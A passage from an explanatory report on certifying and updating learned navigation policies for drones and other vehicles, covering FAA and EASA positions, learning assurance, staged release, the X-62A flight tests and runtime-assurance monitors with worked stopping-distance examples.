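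If each drone in a fleet of 20 kept learning in operation, a policy tested on Monday could have changed by Tuesday. A mechanic could confirm that a drone had left the factory with approved weights, but not that it still had them. After an accident, investigators could not reproduce the drone's behaviour unless it had saved its weights from that moment. If one drone developed a fault, the operator would not know whether to ground the other 19. Differences between the drones could make simultaneous failures less likely than in a fleet with a single policy, but the operator couldn't rely on this without knowing what each drone had learned.

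A policy that keeps changing would also make the remote pilot's job harder. The FAA argues that operators of automated equipment need a solid understanding of how it works and malfunctions. A pilot who has learned that a drone drifts left in gusts can allow for it, but further learning could change how the drone responds and make that correction wrong.

The FAA calls learning systems a research topic and suggests that they may need new regulations, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification. Recurrent certification would be difficult at the pace in this example. Each drone flies 5 hours a week, so with a weekly test it would go through 300 versions between results. The test would be informative only if something else limited how much the policy could change in the meantime, which is the aim of the methods for constraining the learning itself.

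### The regulators' positions

Under the FAA's approach, a manufacturer may record data in service, retrain the AI and deploy the result, but each new version must go through safety assurance. The agency sees advantages in frequent updates made on the ground, since in-service data can quickly expose deficiencies and show how urgently they need correcting. It also accepts that assurance limits how often a manufacturer can update. It wants "sufficient and proportional strategies" for assuring a revision, wording that leaves room for less work on a minor retraining than on a new design.

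Part of the FAA's reasoning is that US aviation regulation relies on designers to take responsibility for what they design. The FAA insists that this includes AI, and it tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, never as a colleague to whom they can pass responsibility. A frozen version suits this arrangement because the designer knows exactly what he or she is responsible for.

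A frozen policy still needs oversight. The manufacturer has to consider the conditions that the aircraft will meet over its service life. If conditions move outside the range it considered, as with the inspection drone's worn battery in winter, the FAA would deal with the change through its continued operational safety programme, as it does for other equipment.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards a written prohibition. In late 2025 it issued NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which is a draft open to public comment. The agency wrote in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Learning would happen offline, and updates would reach the aircraft through controlled and documented changes. Organisations would monitor the AI in service for deviations and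 keep traceable records. EASA said it was deliberately setting boundaries within which innovation could develop, and that it would also limit at first how critical a function AI could perform.

EASA describes this as its position "at this stage", and the proposal is not yet binding. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, EASA's responses were still pending in September, and a second notice was to follow. That notice is meant to connect the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. For a drone that retrains between missions, the two agencies already agree on the main point, that the operator can use flight data to improve the policy but each improved version needs approval as a fixed product.

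The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Freezing a neural network would give engineers time to study it but would not meet that standard, since a fixed set of weights is no easier to interpret than a changing one.

A regulator can cover reinforcement learning without permitting learning during operation, because an engineer can train a policy by trial and reward in a simulator, freeze it and submit it for approval like any other. EASA develops its ideas in concept papers before it writes rules. The second issue, from 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, though EASA warns that it is not definitive guidance. In the summer of 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning,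 along with advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. EASA's announcement does not mention learning during operation.

### A standard still in draft

Requiring certification for every version is useful only if applicants know what evidence will satisfy the authority. For machine learning in aviation, the main attempt to define that evidence is a standard called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it through a joint committee formed in 2019. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which set out why the existing standards could not be relied on for AI.

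Writing the replacement has taken much longer. SAE International and EUROCAE's committee presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 as the target, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that the document was still a draft on 2 October.

The 2025 draft of the first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only models trained offline by supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples with known correct answers. It excludes models that adapt in operation, and applicants cannot use it for anything above level C. The committee's reasoning resembles the general case for freezing. It states in its slides that a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. A model that changed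 in flight would not stay in either category for long.

These limits divide learned navigation policies in a way that has little to do with safety. Imitation learning could plausibly fall within the scope because it is a form of supervised learning, with the pilot's recorded actions as the correct answers. A policy with the same structure would fall outside the scope if it were trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a report on the gaps for reinforcement learning by June 2027, and the committee intends to cover the technique in a second issue. The draft also leaves out information security, so following it would not by itself protect an operator against the forged recordings described earlier.

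The cap at level C is less of an obstacle for small drones than for airliners. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate for systems whose failure could cause loss of control of a small uncrewed aircraft, and calls such aircraft ideal for gaining early experience. A learned flight controller on a passenger aircraft would usually need a higher level. In the meantime, the FAA works with companies through issue papers tailored to each project. This can work for a few pioneering products, but it would be slow for hundreds of operators who each retrain every month.

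### Learning assurance

EASA calls its substitute for traceability "learning assurance". In an early paper on the idea, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), the agency proposed shifting attention to the learning process and its verification, and to whether the data are correct, complete and representative. It said the main difficulty was guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on new operational data.

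Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and the matching tests up the other. EASA adds stages for data, training and checking the trained model, turning the V into a W. For the inspection drone, the team would first define the operating domain, with conditions such as, perhaps, daylight, wind up to 10 metres per second and certain types of bridge. It would then collect flight data representative of those conditions, set some aside for testing, train the policy and verify it against its requirements. After loading the policy onto the drone's computer, the team would check that it still behaved as it had in the laboratory.

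That first definition matters because the team needs a stated domain to judge whether data are representative. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center found that developers had no further guidance on how to write the definition. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) provides a tabular format for writing it.

EASA also wants evidence that the domain contains no gaps in safety. One approach it suggests, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), is to divide the domain into boxes and check the data and the model's stability in each. The number of boxes grows very quickly as conditions are added. Dividing six conditions for the drone (wind speed, wind direction, light, flying speed, distance to the nearest obstacle and battery charge) into ten intervals each gives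 a million boxes. The fleet flies 5,200 hours (312,000 minutes) a year. Even if every minute fell in a different box, more than two-thirds of the boxes would be empty after a year.

Simulated flights can fill the empty boxes, but then the evidence depends on the simulator. The team can also merge boxes or remove impossible combinations, if it can justify each decision. Even in a box with data, the policy could handle the recorded flights well and fail on a slightly different one.

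Another of EASA's objectives calls for a bound on the error the model will make on new data. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a simple one. If a policy fails in a fraction p of n independent test situations, then with 95% confidence its true failure rate is at most

p + √(ln 20 / 2n).

With 10,000 situations and 100 failures, the observed rate is 1% and the bound is about 2.2%. The formula assumes the test situations are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as later flights. Ten thousand images from one afternoon are not independent, and a test set from summer gives no bound for winter. The section on how much evidence an updated policy needs covers the number of test hours for a new version.

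Testing cannot cover every possible input, so researchers have also tried to prove properties of networks mathematically. Suppose a toy policy sets the strength of a turn to max(0, 12 − d), where d is the distance to an obstacle in metres. It follows from the formula that the strength is at least 6 for every d from 0 to 6, including distances nobody tested. Real networks contain many such pieces, and a program has to search through their combinations for a counterexample. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes Reluplex, the first solver of its type built for deep networks, which researchers used to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

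Such proofs are attractive for updates because the team can write the properties once and have a computer check them against each candidate's new weights. But ACAS Xu's networks take a few numbers as input, such as distance and angle. For a policy that works from camera images, engineers would have to define "a cable within 6 metres" in terms of pixels, in every light and against every background. A proof also covers only the properties someone thought to write down.

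### Assurance cases

Together, data reviews, error bounds and proofs have to support a judgement about the vehicle. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on something a reviewer can check.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building such cases. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the model and its deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL. The paper's example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without colliding with anything.

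In an invented example, such a vehicle drives at up to 1 metre per second on a flat warehouse floor with stationary shelves. The hazard is a collision, so the vehicle must stay at least 30 cm from any shelf. Under AMLAS the team would next defend its data, but reinforcement learning may involve no fixed dataset, so the team would have to defend the simulator and the reward instead. It might show that simulated braking distances match measured ones and that no shortcut earns enough reward to make up for passing too close to a shelf. The team would then record how it trained the policy, test the policy in layouts not used in training, and check the finished vehicle on a real floor.

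AMLAS-RL treats this as iterative. If the vehicle clips shelves in narrow aisles during tests, the engineers may change the reward and train again. This produces a different policy, and the old policy's successful tests are not direct evidence about the new one.

The structure of the argument recovers some of what the team lost with traceability, because a reviewer can see which claims need new evidence after a change. Retraining the warehouse vehicle's policy invalidates the claims about its weights, but the list of hazards, the 30 cm requirement and the measurements of braking distance still stand if the floor and the vehicle are the same. This saves less work than it would with conventional code, because everything that depends on the policy's behaviour has to be checked again.

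The developer usually writes the safety case, however, and even a well-organised case can omit a hazard. If nobody had listed flying close to people's heads as a hazard, the drone that preferred the footpath could pass every stage. Independent reviewers therefore need to look for omissions as well as errors in the argument. A vehicle with one simple task shows how to lay out the argument, but an inspection drone would have far more hazards to miss.

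The following table compares conventional software with the two types of AI system.

| | Conventional software | Learned system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Engineers derive each one from the level above, down to the code | Engineers set requirements for behaviour across the operating domain, but cannot derive the weights from them | Engineers also need requirements for what the system may learn |
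| Evidence | Reviews, trace links, tests of each requirement, code coverage | Data quality, tests across the domain, error bounds, proofs of selected properties | All of that for the starting policy, plus evidence that learning will keep it safe |
| Change | Trace links show which evidence to renew | Retraining makes a new version, and engineers must reassess its behaviour | The policy changes in use, before anyone can assess the new version |
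| Monitoring | Operator reports faults and changes in use | Operator also checks whether conditions still match the training data | Operator also has to track the policy itself and be able to restore an earlier one |

### Authorising changes in advance

The main practical objection to certifying every version is that it takes too long, so a strict approval process can prolong one risk while guarding against another. If the invented operator finds in November that its drones struggle in winter wind, and approving a retrained policy takes four months, the new policy won't be ready until March. Until then, the operator could either fly the drones with a known weakness or ground them and leave the bridges uninspected.

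The authority could approve a type of change before anyone makes it. The operator would submit its first policy with a plan stating what it may retrain, on what data, and which tests each new version must pass. A version that complied with the plan could go into service without a new application, and any other would need full assessment. The vehicles would still fly with frozen weights.

For the drones, such a plan might allow retraining on new flights with the same cameras, network structure and operating domain. It might require every candidate to start its turn at least 8 metres from a set of real obstacles. That fixed limit would have stopped the gradual forgetting in the earlier example at the fifth update, when the drone started its turn at 7.7 metres.

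The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a provision of this type. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system that keeps learning after its release does not need a new conformity assessment for changes that its provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The provision has little direct effect on vehicles, because Article 2(2) leaves aircraft and road vehicles largely to the laws of their own sectors. EASA's current proposal, NPA 2025-07, does not extend it to aviation either, because EASA presents the proposal as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, and Article 43 is in Section 5. EASA could write a similar provision for aviation, but it would apply to offline updates, since the proposal excludes learning in operation. The controlled changes that EASA describes and the proportional strategies that the FAA wants are both compatible with such a provision,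 but neither lets a developer release a new policy without asking the regulator.

Advance approval makes the tests more important, because nobody at the authority will look at the policy that passes them. An operator could also get an unsafe policy approved by testing many candidates until one passes by luck. Suppose each unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing. If the operator tests 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A plan would need to limit the number of attempts or require fresh tests, and it would also need to require the operator to report failures as well as successes.

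The idea works best for foreseeable changes, such as worn propellers, replacement motors and another winter on the same bridges. A careful plan would not cover a new camera, which changes what the policy senses, or an unfamiliar region, which may bring hazards missing from the approved tests. The mine-hunting vehicles that have to move from the Baltic to the Strait of Hormuz face this problem, and their operators are among those who can least tolerate a delay.

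## The case for frequent updates through staged release

The operator of a mine-hunting vehicle, or of drones that struggle in winter wind, may be unable to wait months for approval of an update. Supporters of staged release would let operators update often, provided that each new version goes to a few vehicles first and reaches the rest only as evidence comes in. They argue that operation always reveals faults that designers missed, so quick corrections make a fleet safer.

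Suppose a fleet of inspection drones has a policy fault that brings one of them dangerously close to a cable once every 500 flight hours. The fleet flies 100 hours a week, so this happens about every five weeks. If engineers correct the policy but approval takes 17 weeks, the fleet will average 3.4 more close passes while it waits. If the corrected policy reaches every drone in three weeks, the fleet will average 0.6.

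The corrected policy may introduce a worse fault, such as one that causes a close pass every 50 flight hours on average. Staging reduces the number of close passes that follow the first one. It does not prevent the first, which takes about 50 hours of flying to appear, whichever drones fly them. If the operator needs a week to trace the fault and withdraw the policy, a fleet with the new version on all 20 drones will average two more close passes in that week, compared with 0.2 if only two drones have it. The disadvantage is that two drones take five weeks to fly 50 hours, and the other 18 keep the old fault in the meantime.

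A new version of a policy can be worse than the last, as forgetting and the other failures described earlier show. Advocates of fast updating sometimes claim otherwise. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of the US defence company Shield AI, told The War Zone in *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that a fleet which learns together "always gets better". He said that the company's AI fighter pilot won 99.9% of its engagements, and that this was the worst it would ever be. The case for staged release is stronger without Tseng's assumption, because the stages would be pointless if every update were an improvement.

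### Tests before the candidate takes control

The easiest test is to replay recorded missions. Engineers feed the candidate policy the sensor data from past flights and compare its commands with those of the current policy. A computer can replay thousands of hours without putting anyone at risk. But if the policy issues 20 commands a second, and the candidate differs noticeably in 0.1% of them, a year of the fleet's recordings yields about 374,000 differences. Nobody can examine them all, so engineers group similar ones and look at the largest, some of which will be the improvement the team wanted.

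Replay cannot show where the candidate's commands would have led, because each recorded image comes from the place where the old policy took the drone. In flight, a candidate that steers 1 degree left of the recorded course would be 1.7 metres off after 100 metres, but in replay this error never builds up.

A fixed set of regression scenarios tests particular behaviours, such as turning at least 8 metres from a cable, with a pass mark for each. After each fault in service, the team adds the situation that caused it, so that the fault cannot return unnoticed in a later version. The set does not cover faults that nobody has met. It also loses value if developers keep retraining until a candidate passes, because the candidate may improve only on those scenarios. The US Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing military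 AI, therefore requires an independent test set that testers do not share with developers. This test set shares no examples with the training data and includes conditions that the training data lack.

In simulation, the candidate's commands control the simulated vehicle, so a small steering error can grow into a collision. The team can also fly the candidate through thousands of gusts that would be too dangerous to seek out in real flight. But the results depend on what the simulator's builders included. AI agents consistently beat human pilots in simulated air combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, but the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Engineers added one before the agents fought in a real jet.

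For hardware tests, the team runs the candidate on the drone's own computer while a simulator supplies the sensor readings. This can expose delays, as well as errors in converting the network's outputs to motor commands. For example, a policy that has to issue a command every 50 milliseconds may need 30 on an engineer's workstation but 60 on the drone. These bench tests don't reproduce vibration, cold, or the defects of a particular drone, such as a slightly bent camera mount.

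The last test before release is shadow running. During an ordinary mission, the candidate receives live sensor data and computes its commands, but the current policy still flies the drone. The operator can run this test on all 20 drones and collect 100 hours a week, in the current season and on worn equipment. Shadow running also covers the awkward flights that a data reviewer might have discarded. If a remote pilot takes over, the team can check whether the candidate was already computing the same correction. The drone's computer needs enough spare capacity to run the second network without slowing the first.

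In shadow running, as in replay, the drone goes only where the current policy takes it. If that policy keeps the drone 10 metres from cables, shadow running cannot show what the candidate policy would do at 6 metres.

### Release to the fleet and rollback

The candidate's decisions first have real consequences when it controls a drone. The operator might begin with two drones in daylight and light wind, away from footpaths, with a remote pilot watching each one. These flights can reveal unstable corrections, or a safety monitor that reacts badly to the new policy's speed. The drones should not be the newest in the fleet, because fresh batteries and undamaged propellers would make the candidate look better than it is.

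Restrictions that protect people can also keep faults from appearing, since a candidate that handles gusts badly will do well if it flies only in calm weather. Two drones also collect little evidence. They fly 40 hours in four weeks, which gives them only about an 8% chance of encountering a fault that appears once in 500 hours.

The operator then relaxes the restrictions and adds drones, preferably in different weeks. If it moved from two drones to 20 and allowed strong wind at the same time, it could not tell which change had caused a rise in takeovers. Pausing when half the fleet has the new version lets the operator compare ten drones with the other ten in the same weather. A comparison with last month's flights would mix the effects of the new policy and approaching winter.

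Before a release begins, the operator should set the conditions for stopping it. For example, the operator might halt the release if pilots take over twice as often on the new version as on the old. Without such a rule, managers under pressure to finish the release may explain away each takeover. The operator also needs to track more than completed missions and collisions, because those measures would have missed Waymo's school-bus fault.

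If the new version performs badly, the operator can roll back to the previous one. A drone should land before it switches versions, and the old version must still work with any maps or other software that have changed since. Rolling back also brings back the fault that the update was meant to correct. If that fault is serious, the operator may then have to restrict or ground the drones.

The table shows where an operator might first discover various faults in an invented candidate.

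| Fault | Earliest test likely to reveal it | Why earlier tests may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone turns 7.7 metres from a cable instead of 8 | Regression scenarios | Recordings from open stretches contain no cables to avoid |
| Small steering error grows over distance | Simulation | Replay returns the drone to the recorded path |
| Software scales motor commands wrongly | Hardware tests | Engineers ran the candidate on their own computers |
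| Candidate steers badly with frost on the camera | Shadow running in winter | Nobody put frost in the simulator |
| Corrections become unstable on worn motors | Flights on a few older drones | The candidate had never controlled a real motor |
| Drone prefers a route over people's heads | Possibly none | No test counts it as a failure |

The last fault could survive every stage and a full release, because staging adds evidence only about the outcomes an operator measures.

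### The X-62A flight tests

The best-documented example of rapid updating in flight is the X-62A, a modified F-16. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, used it to test AI agents in air combat. The agents learned by trial and reward in simulation before they flew.

The Air Force Research Laboratory reported twelve flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, some of which it ran for a programme separate from DARPA's. Engineers switched from one programme's agent to the other's in minutes several times. Four organisations supplied agents for DARPA's part of the tests. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager reported no major issues but some differences from the simulated results. The team could then correct agents using data from the real aircraft.

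DefenseScoop (2024) dates DARPA's 21 test flights to between December 2022 and September 2023. The War Zone reported that they fell into three test periods, with nearly daily reprogramming. Engineers made changes overnight and flew the aircraft the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead counts the 21 flights as missions completed before the dogfights against a crewed F-16 began. The Air Force's figure of more than 100,000 changed lines of software is a poor measure of how much the agents learned, since retraining can change every weight in a network without changing a line of code.

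The team introduced the dogfights in steps. The X-62A flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, then head-on passes in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently, but they did not need to during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). DARPA's programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they had not needed to during the earlier flights either.

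That is a good result for the test method but weak evidence about any one agent. Because there were several suppliers and the agents changed nearly every day, no version can have flown many of the 21 missions. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory attributed the fast updates to the aircraft's safety system. The team could release a barely tested agent because the team relied on the pilots and the safety system, which did not change overnight. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify such agents for flight-critical systems.

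Larger changes have taken longer than a night. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a team training a new kind of network and flying it on the X-62A within six months, and notes that earlier agents could take years. At that time, the aircraft's tests did not include real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents. An agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft in April 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin claims 27 intercepts in eight flights in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Integrating the agents with the aircraft and ground-testing them took three months.

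In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet. The aircraft has equipment that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. Pilots have stayed on board throughout these tests, whereas a remote pilot may have a delayed signal or none.

### Loon's balloons and Shield AI's claim

Loon, an Alphabet company, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access until it closed in 2021. Such balloons steer only by moving up or down to find a wind blowing the right way, so the navigation policy has to use uncertain wind forecasts to choose a height.

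*Systems and Methods for Navigating Aerial Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, Gendron-Bellemare and Gong, 2021), a patent application, describes how a policy could get from training to flight. Several learning systems train policies in simulators at the same time, and a program scores each policy by the reward it earns. Policies that reach a set threshold go to an "operation-ready" server, where the control system selects one to fly. A flight computer then turns that policy's choices into commands. This process gives the operator a clear record of which policies may fly, but a single score is a limited test because the reward may leave out a hazard.

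Loon also tested its policy on real balloons. A 2020 paper in *Nature* reported deployments at several places around the world, including a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific Ocean in which the learned controller outperformed the company's previous algorithm. This remains one of the clearest cases of a policy trained in simulation and then used in a working fleet. The experiment is stronger evidence for comparing a candidate with the current system in flight than for frequent updates, since a successful first deployment shows little about the tenth retraining. Balloons also drift slowly, and over an ocean a poor choice of height usually reduces coverage before it endangers anyone, whereas a drone beside a power line has much less time to recover.

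Shield AI and the aerospace company Honeywell said in 2026 that Honeywell's engineers achieved autonomous flight after six weeks of training with Shield AI's Hivemind software, compared with an estimated 54 weeks without it. According to Terrill, who reported the companies' statement, the engineers began in late April and flew a multirotor drone autonomously in mid-June. On 8 July, the drone took off by itself, followed a route, avoided a no-fly zone and returned. In October, after three months of work on a model to detect and track targets, one aircraft found a target and passed it to another, which flew there and delivered a payload.

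The 54 weeks is the companies' estimate, and they describe no comparison team that built the same system without Hivemind. The six weeks cover building a first working system, which is a different task from showing that a change to an existing policy has made nothing worse. Hivemind supplies route planning, mission management and communication between aircraft, so much of the saving may come from reusing software. The companies said they wanted to avoid rebuilding confidence in every new system, which is reasonable for components that stay the same. But Honeywell's new detection model and its effect on the route planner would still need their own evidence.

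### What triggers fresh approval on the road

Road-vehicle rules differ mainly in whether an authority acts before or after an update. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021, covers software updates to road vehicles in Europe, Japan and other places that apply it. These places use type approval, in which an authority approves a model before the manufacturer sells it. The manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates and, before each update, must assess and record whether it affects any approved system, such as braking or steering.

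A manufacturer can release an update under its own procedures if the update doesn't affect an approved system. If it changes something the approval covers, the approval authority must extend the approval or grant a new one. The need for approval depends on the update's effect on the vehicle, so a small retraining that changed how a car brakes could need approval when a large rewrite of its music player did not. The process therefore relies heavily on the manufacturer's first assessment, which for a retrained policy would have to be based on tests.

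Regulation 156 also requires a vehicle to return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, if an update fails or stops partway. This protects against a faulty installation, but it would not detect a policy that installed correctly and drove worse than the one it replaced.

The same UN forum has drafted a broader regulation on automated driving. It combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case and reporting from vehicles in service. The forum scheduled its vote for June 2026, and new UN vehicle regulations usually enter into force at least six months after adoption. Manufacturers therefore still work under Regulation 156 for updates in late 2026.

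In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards instead of seeking type approval. They can send out new driving software without NHTSA's prior approval, although states may impose their own conditions. Under federal recall rules, a manufacturer that decides a vehicle has a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and then provide a remedy. A correction sent over the air can count as a recall, as it did for Tesla and Waymo. This system suits frequent updates, but it gives NHTSA no chance to stop a bad one before it reaches the road.

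### What triggers fresh approval for military vehicles

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies only to weapon systems. It does not cover an unarmed cargo vehicle or a drone that maps minefields, even if they navigate by a learned policy. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them.

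A modified weapon needs this senior review again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much from those approved that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Retraining an armed boat's navigation policy for waters it already patrols might not require another review, but sending the boat to a crowded strait might, even with the same policy.

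Before the department revised the directive, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, urged it to define how the senior review would handle retraining. The 2023 wording includes algorithms in the test but leaves the meaning of "substantially" to judgement. However, the test compares the modified weapon with the one that officials approved, which guards against gradual drift, such as the drone's turning 5% later after every update.

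Changes too small for a senior review still need testing. The directive requires the armed services to test any change made after a system's initial operational test. In practice this includes regression testing, or repeating earlier tests to check that the change has not broken something that used to work. The services must also monitor for changes in the design or the surroundings that require further tests, so a navigation policy may need retesting in new conditions even if it has not changed.

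The department's 2024 testing manual goes further and requires testing to keep pace with the AI model's development, including while the system is in service. But the manual focuses on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning, the method used to train the X-62A's agents, until test procedures mature.

These rules may soon change. Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons in June 2026. A separate software instruction, which took effect on 8 September, directs the department to deliver software continuously and to connect operational evaluation to the delivery process, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*.

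The instruction keeps human approval in fast updates. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, people must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Developers must also record the models and important datasets they use to generate or test software. These rules cover using AI to write code, and it is less clear how they apply when a training program changes a policy's weights.

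### Whether staged release tests on the public

Critics of staged release object that the operator collects safety evidence by putting other people at risk. People near a vehicle seldom know which software version it is running. The pilots in the X-62A accepted the risk as part of their work, but a pedestrian under an inspection drone has not agreed to help test its new policy and probably gets nothing from the update.

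Supporters reply that every new version has a first day in service, however much it has been tested. Certification can reduce the chance of a fault, but releasing a certified version to the whole fleet at once exposes more people to whatever the tests missed than a staged release would. Keeping an old version with a known fault also puts bystanders at risk, and they have no more agreed to that risk than to the risk from a new version.

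The reply holds only if the candidate is likely to be safer than the policy it replaces. In the example at the start of this section, the old policy causes a close pass once in 500 hours. Suppose the candidate corrects that fault but has a 10% chance of having the new fault, which causes a close pass once in 50 hours. Its expected rate is 0.1 × 1/50, which is also once in 500 hours, so the first flights are no safer for bystanders on average. If ground tests reduce the chance of the new fault to 2%, the expected rate falls to once in 2,500 hours. The tests therefore justify the release, and an operator that skips them because it can roll back exposes bystanders to faults that a simulator could have found.

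An update that only makes inspections faster is harder to defend. If the old policy has no known safety fault, any chance that the update introduces one leaves bystanders worse off, while the operator gets the benefit. Such updates could reasonably face a stricter standard, with longer shadow running and first flights over closed sites.

The operator also shouldn't be the only judge of whether to continue a release, because it pays for delays while other people bear much of the risk. An independent safety manager with the power to stop a release would help, as would a way for outsiders to report problems. The drone operator would have to set up that reporting channel, since few people who walk under a power line have anything like the cameras on Austin's school buses.

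## The case for a verified monitor and backup controller

The third position generalizes the X-62A's arrangement, in which the pilots and safety system stayed the same while the agents changed. If a small, trusted monitor can always keep the vehicle safe, engineers can verify the monitor once and then change the learned policy as often as they like.

This approach is appealing because the part that needs verification is simple. A rule that compares a distance with a speed may take one page of conventional code, which engineers can trace to a requirement. The rule stays the same when retraining changes all 5,444 numbers in a small network. Engineers need to know only whether the vehicle could still escape harm after carrying out a command, not why the policy issued it.

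### How runtime assurance works

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and ASTM International's standard practice F3269 covers it for aircraft. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture. Early uses of Simplex included safely updating a control system while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

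A Simplex vehicle has an unverified main controller (here the learned policy), a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches control of the motors between them. In each control cycle, the policy proposes a command and the monitor predicts where it would take the vehicle. If the backup could take over there and still keep the vehicle safe, the monitor sends the command to the motors. Otherwise it blocks the command and switches to the backup. The monitor has to predict at least one step ahead because a single bad command could put the vehicle in a state where the backup can no longer keep it safe.

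In the original design, the backup kept control until a person switched the main controller back on, so the first alarm would often end an inspection drone's mission. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a rule for returning control automatically. The condition for returning control has to be stricter than the condition for taking it away, or the two controllers could keep swapping at the boundary.

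Their simulated rover, for example, needs 0.2 metres to brake from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The designers added 0.2 metres of clearance and 1 centimetre for obstacles that protrude between the sensors' lines of sight. At full speed, the backup therefore takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. The policy regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which leaves room for five more steps at full speed.

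### The recoverable set and stopping distance

The recoverable set consists of the states from which the backup can still avoid harm. It must contain no unsafe state, and a vehicle that starts inside it and follows the backup must stay inside it. A vehicle can be within every limit and still be outside this set. For example, a drone 2 metres from a wall is safe if hovering, but it will hit the wall if flying towards it at 10 metres per second.

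Suppose the invented inspection drone flies at speed v towards an obstacle. Its brakes take effect after a delay of t seconds and then slow it by a metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

vt + v²/(2a).

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², a drone at 10 m/s travels 2 metres before the brakes act and 12.5 metres while braking, or 14.5 metres in all. The engineers therefore set the monitor to brake whenever an obstacle is within 15 metres. An update then trains the policy to cross open ground at 14 m/s.

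| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Result if the monitor brakes at 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.1 m | Drone stops 10.9 m from the obstacle |
| 10 m/s | 14.5 m | Drone stops 0.5 m from the obstacle |
| 14 m/s | 27.3 m | Drone hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s |

The monitor's code has not changed and would still pass all its old tests. But its threshold was adequate only up to about 10.2 m/s, and the old policy happened to stay below that speed. A monitor that calculates the stopping distance from the current speed would brake at 27.3 metres and prevent the collision. It would also let the drone approach a cable slowly to photograph it, because at 2 m/s the drone needs only 0.9 metres to stop. The fixed threshold would keep it 15 metres away.

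### Control barrier functions

A monitor that waits until the last moment and then brakes as hard as possible makes for rough flying. A control barrier function lets engineers intervene earlier and more gently. They choose a function b that measures the vehicle's safety margin. It is zero or positive when the vehicle is safe and negative when it is not. For the drone, b could be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. Schoellig and colleagues give a rule for vehicles that receive commands at regular intervals, and a simple version of it is

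b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −αb(x).

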